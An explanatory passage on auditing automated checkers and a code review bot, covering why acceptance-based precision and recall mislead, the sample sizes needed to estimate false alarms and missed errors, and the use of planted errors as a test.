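Records of what users accept are easy to collect but can be misleading. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes how the company evaluates its code review bot. A language model lists the suggestions that people and the bot made on each proposed change, then records which ones appear in the final code. "Precision" is the share of the bot's suggestions that developers adopted, and "recall" is the share of all adopted suggestions that came from the bot. Neither figure accounts for bugs that nobody noticed.

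OpenHands also scores the bot's precision as 100% on any change where it makes no suggestions. If the bot makes no suggestions on half the changes, and developers adopt half its suggestions on each of the others, its average precision is 75%. The company reports that changes now take 58% less time to approve and merge than they did before it introduced the bot. That is useful if the bot caused it, but faster reviews aren't necessarily more accurate.

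To measure correctness, an auditor has to check a random sample of claims against the source, preferably without seeing the checker's verdicts. Suppose the checker from the earlier example examines 100,000 claims a month. It flags 7,550 claims, including 2,700 that are in fact wrong, and accepts 92,450, including 300 that are wrong. The auditor doesn't know how many claims in either group are wrong.

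For a share p, the sample size needed for a margin of error m, with 95% confidence, is roughly

n = 3.84 × p × (1 − p) / m²

The auditor needs to check about 350 flags to measure a precision of about 36% to within 5 percentage points. At three minutes each, this takes less than 18 hours. The sample also gives a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, because nearly all the accepted claims are correct. If 64% of the 7,550 flags are false, there are about 4,830 false alarms among roughly 97,000 correct claims, a rate of about 5%.

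Missed errors are much harder to measure. A sample of 350 accepted claims would contain only about one error on average, and would have roughly a one in three chance of containing none. If a sample of n claims contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 350 claims, that is 0.86%, or about 790 missed errors, so the detection rate could be as low as 77%. Measuring the actual rate of 0.32% to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 12,400 claims and 620 hours.

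An auditor can reduce this work by sampling more heavily from claims that a second model disputes, as Masimov and colleagues did. The auditor must then give those claims less weight when estimating the number of missed errors, or the estimate will be too high.

Another method is to plant known errors in a private copy of the text and count how many the checker flags. With 300 planted errors, the auditor could measure a detection rate of 90% to within about 3.4 percentage points. But planted errors may be harder or easier to find than real ones. The bugs that contractors planted for CriticGPT were harder for people to find than ChatGPT's own mistakes, whereas the checkers in the InFi-Check study did better on planted errors than on real ones. The auditor therefore still needs to read some of the claims the checker accepted, and should keep any real errors among them for later tests.
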